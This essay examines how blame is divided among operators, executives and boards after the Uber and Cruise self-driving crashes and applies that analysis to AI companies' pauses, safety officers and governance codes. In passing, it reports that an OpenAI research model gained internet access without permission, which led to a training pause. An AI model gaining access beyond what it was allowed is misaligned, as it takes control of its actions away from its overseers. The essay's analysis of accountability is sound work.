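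A prosecutor from another county decided whether to charge Uber, because the local county attorney's office had previously worked with the company. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019), so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought that Uber had been careful enough, that the law did not cover what it had done, or that the evidence was too weak. She did not discuss any individual executive.

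### The safeguards Uber removed

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was harsher about the company, calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put safety first, as reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

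A probable cause and a contributing factor differ mostly in emphasis, and several of Uber's decisions may also have been but-for causes. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Later tests suggested that the standard Volvo would have avoided a pedestrian in Herzberg's position or slowed considerably before hitting her. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left the Volvo's braking on. It could presumably have done this earlier, although the fix looks more obvious in hindsight.

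Uber had also removed the second operator about five months before the crash. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both will be looking away only about 11% of the time. An operator would also be more embarrassed to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

Uber told investigators that the new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person, and that having one per car let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees heard the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, although Uber says cost was not a factor. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, since running more cars with the same staff yields more miles for the same wages.

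The remaining safeguard was a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed hers. The division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

These were decisions at the blunt end, and the NTSB described them in detail. But none of its 19 findings concerns a particular executive. The NTSB reported that the division removed the second operator, but not who proposed, opposed or approved the change. This suits the NTSB's purpose, which is to prevent accidents, not to assign fault. But it also means that the only individual employee in the findings is the one with the least power. Perrow's complaint about inquiries that blame a safety culture applies here, because no one can question a culture in court.

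### Would another operator have watched the road?

Other operators broke the phone rule. Adam Caplinger photographed something at a red light on his first day alone in a car. A recording showed him still typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster telling operators to leave their phones alone, took a picture of a plane's trail. Uber fired both men. Both told Wired they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

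Psychologists call the underlying problem automation complacency. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works gradually stop paying attention, and they watch it less closely the more reliable it is. When Google let employees test its self-driving cars on their commutes in 2013, some of them slept while the cars drove on the highway. Google ended the experiment within weeks.

An operator's own experience was also a poor guide to the danger. Vasquez had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, while Uber's whole fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. If one trip in 50,000 ends in a death, an operator has a 99.85% chance of completing 73 trips without one. Uber could judge the risk much better because it had every car's records. It also used motorized dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, while testing software that did not account for jaywalking.

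Still, taking a photograph at a red light is a smaller lapse than having a show on for a whole trip. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but it kept no record of how many recordings its managers had checked, so nobody can say how unusual Vasquez was. Most operators in her position would probably have looked away sometimes, but perhaps not many would have for a third of the trip. She deserves some blame, but there is little reason to think a different operator would have made the testing safe.

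Uber seems to have reached a similar conclusion. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it made two changes that help any operator: it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### What Uber's executives had heard

Five days before the crash, Uber operations manager Robbie Miller emailed the head of the self-driving division, other senior executives and company lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that he warned them that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. He also asked the company to put a second operator back in each car and to reduce the size of the fleet.

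The email's warning about a safeguard was about as specific as a warning can be, but five days left little time to act on it. An executive who read it and ordered a review for the following week might have seemed conscientious if nobody had died. The email would also mean less if managers sent many like it. The older evidence is stronger in one respect, because the company had fired nine operators by February for using their phones, so somebody in management knew that the rule was not enough. The published accounts do not show how senior the people who knew this were.

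Uber ousted Travis Kalanick, the chief executive who had set the pace, in 2017, a few months before it announced that operators would work alone. Kalanick had described self-driving cars as a race in which Uber had to at least tie for first to survive. Employees recall leaders telling operators throughout 2017 to "crush miles", and by late that year the cars were driving 84,000 miles a week.

This comes close to a real substitution test. The company replaced its chief executive, and the division then removed a safeguard, the second operator, from its testing. Perhaps competition with Google would have pushed any chief executive the same way. Or perhaps the division had planned the change under Kalanick, and his successor had not yet looked at it closely. The head of the division may matter more than either chief executive. Whoever held that job had a duty to know why the second operator was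 there before removing the position, but the public record has too little detail to show how culpable that person was.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also attributed automation complacency to Uber's managers. In his view, they removed the second operator because everything was going so well, just as Vasquez stopped watching because the car had always driven without trouble. The comparison is a fair explanation, but it excuses the managers less than Vasquez because they had months to think and a camera in every car.

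Managers at Uber could in turn blame the state. Arizona's governor had courted the company, and the state did not require it to apply for permission to test. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before testing begins. Nobody in the state government faced charges either.

### What Cruise told people

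Cruise's cars had no operator. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The driver fled. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and General Motors (GM), which owned about 79% of Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why regulators had not heard about the dragging. The firm's lawyers collected over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Their review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, is unusually detailed about who knew what and when, almost to the minute.

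The first news reports blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department had not mentioned it. Cruise's executives had a short video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first. They spent the night trying to correct the story, and one of them wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement that did not mention that the taxi had dragged her. The lawyers found no conclusive evidence that any senior executive knew about the dragging by then.

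At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted that the car had apparently moved on with the woman underneath. At 6:25 a.m. the chief operating officer, Gil West, alerted six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. The leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the public statement because, one participant recalled, the company would lose credibility by editing it. For the rest of the day, communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

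Cruise treated regulators differently. Employees played, or tried to play, the full video for them and waited for questions. In several meetings a poor internet connection made the video freeze or go blank, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

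### What Vogt controlled and knew

Vogt had a great deal of control over what the press heard. He chose a four-second extract from the video, which Cruise never released, and said that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval. The person who reported this remark could not remember whether Vogt made it at the 12:15 a.m. or the 6:45 a.m. meeting, but the lawyers think the earlier one is more likely. The timing matters because at 12:15 he was trying to correct a false story, but by 6:45 he had reason to know that his own company's story was incomplete.

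Vogt did, however, take part in the discussion about whether to change the statement. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the lawyers attribute the decision not to change it to the senior leadership team as a whole and do not expressly implicate Vogt. So the record shows that he knew and could probably have insisted on a correction, but it doesn't show what he argued for. That is enough to criticize him for the statement to the press. The evidence against him over what regulators were told is weaker, because other people ran those meetings, though he too could have asked afterwards what was said.

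A few hours later, engineers asked Vogt and West whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. The two men decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning a very rare combination of events. The decision is easy to condemn in hindsight. Before the accident, Cruise had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. If one such accident happens every five million miles, the chance of another in the next 100,000 miles is about 2%.

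But a single accident is too little data for a reliable estimate, and the engineers had found a specific fault, so the car was likely to behave the same way in a similar collision. Uber grounded its fleet the day after Herzberg's death. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for about three more weeks, then recalled 950 systems to install software that would have kept the car still. Reasonable executives might have disagreed on 3 October about whether to wait.

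### Explanation or faults of character?

In their conclusions, the lawyers blame poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the public. Most of these are descriptions that also express disapproval, and "poor leadership" would fit easily on Dekker's list of labels.

The lawyers' chronology explains more than their conclusions do. As far as anyone has shown, the public statement was honest when Cruise published it, but it became misleading a few hours later. Correcting it then would have brought more bad headlines for people who felt the first ones had been unfair. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but one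 employee said the staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. Cruise had also left the official accident reports mainly to a paralegal, and the first two did not mention the dragging.

The lawyers also wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". Vogt, the chief executive, had wanted to approve every word to the press, but nobody had taken responsibility for making sure that every regulator heard the same facts. A company can fix that by making somebody responsible for it.

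The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, partly because it sent the full video to the federal road safety agency the same day. Smith thinks that Cruise did mislead the public, and that at some point this became intentional. In a message that supports this view, one employee described the leaders as leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

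New leaders might well have corrected the statement, but they would not automatically have fixed the late notification, the abandoned plan or the paralegal's workload. Luu, who analysed the review on his website, argues that much of the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies. If so, a typical replacement from the same industry might have behaved much as Vogt did. That would not excuse telling reporters something false, but it would make the change of leaders less reassuring.

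### Who left Cruise, and who was not examined

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and nine other executives left in December. According to Lynch (2023), they included West; Jeffrey Bleich, the chief legal officer; and David Estrada and Prashanthi Raman, two heads of government affairs. The law firm counted 11 departures among people directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators. Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce, so many people who had no say in what happened probably lost their jobs too.

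Quinn Emanuel's review examined what Cruise said about the accident, hardly addressed who was responsible for the accident itself, and left the safety of the cars to engineers. Consultants from the firm Exponent examined the collision and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. A human driver might not have driven on with her underneath, however. Cruise blacked out much of the consultants' analysis before publishing it, so the public knows roughly why the car pulled over, but not who decided that it should pull over after a collision it classified as minor, or how Cruise had tested that decision.

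The lawyers also wrote little about anyone above Vogt. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board (Fortune, 2024), yet Smith found nothing in the review about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about its dealings with Cruise. The main exception is a detail that reflects well on GM, that Cruise finally mentioned the dragging in an official report "at the urging of GM". GM was also a client of the law firm.

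Cruise's leaders made the decisions of 3 October within hours, and GM may have had no part in them. But a board approves a chief executive's plans for expansion, and Cruise's executives worried about bad publicity partly because they wanted to expand. The lawyers were not asked to determine whether GM had pressed them to grow faster than was safe. A parent company can gain from distancing itself from a subsidiary's failures, much as Reason thought managers gain when an inquiry stops at a worker.

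### Why the blame settled where it did

The two cases differ most obviously in what went wrong. Vasquez failed to act in the last seconds before a crash, a failure only an operator can make, while Cruise's leaders failed to correct a public statement, which is usually a decision for senior people. Cruise's taxi also had nobody at the wheel. The only driver to blame was the Nissan's, so attention moved up to the company. Uber's car had someone in the driver's seat, and people tend to hold a human more responsible when the partner is a machine, as Nyilasy and colleagues found with bank employees.

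The public record also covers Vasquez and Vogt in more detail than the people above them. A camera had filmed Vasquez's eyes, and a streaming company could show what was playing. Cruise's leaders had discussed their options in written messages that the lawyers could read. No comparable record has become public of the meeting at which Uber's managers gave up the second operator, or of what GM's directors said to Vogt about growth. Those decisions may have been reasonable. But prosecutors and investigators could examine the conduct of Vasquez and Vogt closely, and they said much less about the people who had set the terms of their work.

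## Assigning responsibility inside AI companies

The public learned little about what Uber's managers or GM's directors had decided before their cars hurt anyone. In 2026 the leaders of two AI companies made some comparable decisions publicly when they stopped or postponed work on their most powerful models. Those decisions help show how much choice executives have before an accident, and therefore how much they can fairly be held responsible for afterwards.

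### Leaders who stopped work

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its safety policy, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

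From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained internet access without permission. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone its next models' pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse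 improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

OpenAI's pauses followed an incident or a worrying test, whereas Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay is therefore better evidence that a chief executive can act on a risk before it has hurt anyone. It also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company with that much new money can afford to wait six weeks. Its leaders may find waiting harder once they have quarterly forecasts to meet, since Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that had only just met their forecasts.

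Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on the decisions of its developers and the societies that govern them. People who defend holding executives responsible start from the same premise. A chief executive who has published this view would find it awkward to argue after an accident that his choices had made no difference.

### What one company's restraint achieves

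Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the world as a whole may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The company loses little progress because research continues while the large training run is delayed. Lifland thinks the true setback is slightly longer than the estimate.

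As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up, the 14-day wait would do more than the six weeks, because it would recur with every such model. Lifland's group estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that it would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The paper uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group, so the two results are not independent.

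None of these figures measures whether Anthropic's next model will be safer. A six-week pause might be enough to fix a serious security weakness even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only two days. But anyone judging an executive's restraint should ask what work stopped, since the number of weeks can be misleading.

The leaders themselves have asked for outside help. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter to ask the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and their companies endorsed it. Both companies have also acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival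 released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Competition excuses an executive more for some harms than for others, as it did for the banks that relied on the same formula before 2008. A chief executive who delays his own model cannot stop others from building dangerous AI. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. But a chief executive does control how long his company tests a model before customers use it. If the model injures someone because of a fault that another month of testing would have found, a rival's release date is little excuse for having hurried.

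### Two resignations

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, by the newsletter writer Jack Hopkins (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month.

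David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, Digital Market Reports reported that month.

Resignations are weak evidence about a culture because people who are content to stay rarely make the news. If 5,000 people work at a company and 10% leave each year, a few of those 500 will probably leave angry under almost any leadership. Coxon and Robinson were better placed than most to judge, since Coxon could compare two companies and Robinson could see whether the safety reports matched what he knew of the work. But "broken" is the kind of verdict Dekker warned about, and it doesn't identify a decision that anyone could examine.

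Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence because he was still working at Anthropic and had little to gain by agreeing. It supports the claim that the company was building something it did not yet know how to make safe, but it doesn't show that Amodei had ignored a particular warning. It also suggests that a senior employee could speak publicly against the company's interests. Amodei had also changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from the same month, he says that events of the last few months had convinced him that companies must slow down.

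OpenAI's pauses support the second part of its reply to Robinson, though they came after problems had arisen. To learn more about either culture, investigators would need dated records of objections, like the email Robbie Miller sent at Uber, and evidence of what happened to the people who objected.

### Who has to decide

Dekker and his critics disagree less about what to do before an accident than about what to do after one. Dekker wants outsiders to look for drift and a board member who will say no. People who stress executives' duties want each duty assigned to a particular person. Both sides can support giving someone the authority to stop a release and requiring the chief executive to listen to that person. A follower of Dekker might still worry that, after an accident, the list of duties will be used to decide whom to blame.

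The most detailed assignment is in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The code, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
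- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to internal auditors or outsiders, who check that the rest is working.

A company can use these measures to show that it has met its commitment, but it still chooses who makes the final decision on a release. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk. The company must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and send a report to the EU's AI Office. A company that doesn't sign the code can show in other ways that it follows the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine the company, rather than the executive responsible for the risk, up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover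 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rule about support and monitoring resembles Andrew Hopkins's recommendation for mines, that the person monitoring gas should not depend on a manager with a production target. A company can easily satisfy the rule on paper by appointing a chief risk officer with no product to run, even if her job still depends on someone responsible for several products.

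California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each company choose its decision-makers. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its internal governance. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks. Employees who work on these risks can report concerns anonymously, and the law protects them from retaliation. The company must share their reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

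The quarterly reports may matter more than the penalties. They make it harder for a director to say that nobody told him, and the chief executive cannot cancel them the way the chief executive of the invented chemical company cancelled his monthly list. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code creates a personal duty like the one under which the New Zealand court convicted Tony Gibson.

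Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 version of the company's responsible scaling policy, this officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its release, and they share the decision with the board. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, who must tell the board about any that pose a material risk. The policy sets no penalty for breaking it.

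In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to ignore or dismiss, but Kaplan would have been judging the results of research he helped to lead. Someone more independent would probably have less influence, so neither choice is clearly better.

OpenAI's public documents are more specific about processes than about people. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, has a section on responsibility that assigns compliance to two OpenAI companies and oversight in Europe to the board of the Irish one. The section doesn't name an executive responsible for any of the risks, though the document is only a public summary for EU purposes. The 2025 version of OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he chooses. An internal Safety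 Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. The board has had that power since 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*. But shortly before that, the directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, so the power to overrule him may be hard to use.

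For each release, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that judgement out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used for nuclear plants, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for three stages, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

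A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as Allinson thought it should have been on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. It also creates a record before any accident, so investigators can rely less on hindsight. Because nobody can yet measure these risks well, a safety case will still depend on judgement, which makes it more important to record who made the judgement and who disagreed.

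*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues. OpenAI promises a plan to correct the problem if it finds that it has not followed the EU code. Such a plan helps with prevention, but OpenAI could fix a process without asking an executive why he ignored it.

### A release with less testing

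An invented case shows how these duties might apply. A company is about to release a model that carries out long office tasks, such as copying a clinic's patient records into a new system. The model omits an allergy warning about once in 2,000 tasks, but nobody knows this yet.

The company's rule requires ten weeks of testing, in which an engineer's team checks 200 tasks a week by hand. The company tested its last three models for nine, seven and six weeks, and nothing went wrong. This time the chief executive allows four weeks because a rival is about to release a similar model. The safety lead emails him that such a short test could miss rare errors, which would matter most in medical records and payments. He suggests withholding the model from clinics for another six weeks, which would cost about 5% of the first quarter's sales. The chief executive refuses. The tests find nothing, the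 safety lead signs the approval, and the engineer writes "testing complete" in a report to the board. Two months later a patient dies after receiving a drug she was allergic to.

A ten-week test would have had a 63% chance of finding the fault, compared with 33% for the four-week test. Given that the first four weeks of testing found nothing, another six weeks would have had about a 45% chance of finding it. The cut was therefore slightly less likely than not to have been a but-for cause of the death. If the alternative was the six-week test that had become usual, the chance falls to about 18%.

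| | Causal responsibility | Role responsibility | Culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Her report hid the missing tests from the board | To report the tests accurately | Slight: earlier reports had used the same words |
| Safety lead | He signed the approval and did not go to the board | To judge whether the testing was enough | Moderate, depending on what objecting would have cost him |
| Chief executive | He cut the tests and let clinics in | To decide whether the risk was worth taking | Greatest: he had read the warning and refused a cheap precaution |
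| Board | It set a sales target that assumed an early release | To oversee the chief executive and protect people who object | Moderate: it never asked how many tests the team had run |

The chief executive is culpable because he knew that the shorter test was more likely to miss rare errors, and he took that chance with other people's patients. He is culpable whether or not the missing weeks of testing would have revealed the fault, but that uncertainty matters to a court deciding whether the company must compensate the family.

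The safety lead is the hardest to judge. He had the right to take the dispute to the board. But suppose he had done so a year earlier, the board had supported the chief executive, and nobody had invited him to a planning meeting for the next three months. Most people in his place might then have sent only an email. That would partly excuse him and shift some of the criticism to the people who taught him that objecting was useless.

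The safety lead's plan also had a weakness unrelated to the cut. Clinics would give the model 10,000 tasks a week and could expect it to lose about five warnings in that time, but even ten weeks of testing had a 37% chance of finding none. If he could have asked for a larger test, he should have. If he had asked and the board had refused to pay for more staff, the inquiry should cover that refusal too.

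### A review to learn and a review to judge

Reviewers who follow Dekker would first ask why four weeks seemed reasonable. They would find that testing had shrunk with each model and that each safe release had made the next cut look normal. They would ask how the engineers came to describe a shortened test as "complete", and whether the safety lead had objected to earlier cuts that caused no trouble. If he objected to every release, the chief executive had less reason to treat this email as unusual. They might recommend that the board see how many tests were planned and how many were performed, and that the company keep a new model away from medical records until it has passed a much larger test.

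Reviewers concerned with accountability would ask who had the authority to decide, what each person knew on the day of the release, and what else that person could have done. They would compare the chief executive's refusal with the duties he had accepted, and decide what he and the company owed the patient's family. To limit hindsight bias, they could ask experienced managers who have not heard of the death whether they would have let the clinics in.

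The two reviews need some of the same facts, but there are good reasons to keep them separate. The engineer is less likely to explain why she wrote "complete" if the people listening can fire her. An executive who expects punishment may bring a lawyer or refuse to talk, as Anglo's managers did over Grosvenor. Aviation has long separated the two jobs. International rules keep safety investigations apart from proceedings that assign blame, and American law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

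A company could abuse the separation between blameless reviews and reviews of whether leaders met their duties by holding only the blameless kind. A chief executive could then support an inquiry into his own decision and announce that the company had learned from it, without being held accountable. OpenAI's framework commits its staff to investigate an incident's root cause and says they "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", but it describes no review of whether leaders met their duties.

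The two teams should probably hold separate interviews but share the documents. The learning team could keep what the engineer told it confidential, while both teams read the safety lead's email, the test results and the minutes of the release meeting. Someone should secure those records on the first day, before anyone can alter them. The learning team should usually report first, because a quick dismissal can make everyone else stop investigating. In the meantime, the board could suspend the chief executive from release decisions.

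The chief executive should not choose the people who judge him. In many cases a board committee could run the accountability review, but here the board also needs to explain its own actions, so outsiders should run it and be free to criticize the directors. Amodei wants the law to put independent evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could record who objected before a release, though staff may speak less freely around them if the evaluators' notes can later be used to punish someone.

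Amodei wants companies to be legally liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He adds that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. His proposal addresses what a company might owe to others, but not how it should divide responsibility among its own people.

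### The safety officer as scapegoat

Naming a safety officer can make blame easier to avoid. After the patient's death, the chief executive could truthfully say that the safety lead had approved the release. The public would see the safety lead's signature but might never see his email, and the board could dismiss him and appoint a successor with just as little power. This would repeat the mistake of blaming operators, with the safety officer in the operator's place.

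The experiments on proxy blame suggest that the danger is real, since some students blamed even the newly arrived principal. People may see an officer with "safety" or "responsible" in her title as representing safety, whether or not she could have stopped anything. No experiment described so far has tested such a title, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Companies can reduce the risk by giving the officer authority to match the duty. She should be able to delay a release, hire enough testers, and speak to the board without the chief executive in the room. If he can overrule her, he should have to do so in writing, with reasons. He should also sign every release, so that her signature adds a check without replacing his responsibility. The board, rather than the chief executive, should decide her pay and whether she keeps her job.

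People with more authority also have more to answer for. An officer who can stop a release but fails to read the test results deserves criticism, and not all criticism of her is scapegoating. The substitution test can help locate the fault. If a capable replacement with the same powers would have stopped the release, the failure was at least partly hers. If the replacement would have written the same email and received the same answer, the problem lay above her.

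Before anything goes wrong, a board can check whether the post has real power by asking how often the officer has delayed a release and what happened to her afterwards. Suppose she has approved 20 releases without delaying any. If one release in ten warranted a delay, the chance that none of the 20 did would be only about 12%. The directors should then ask her in private whether she ever wanted to delay one.
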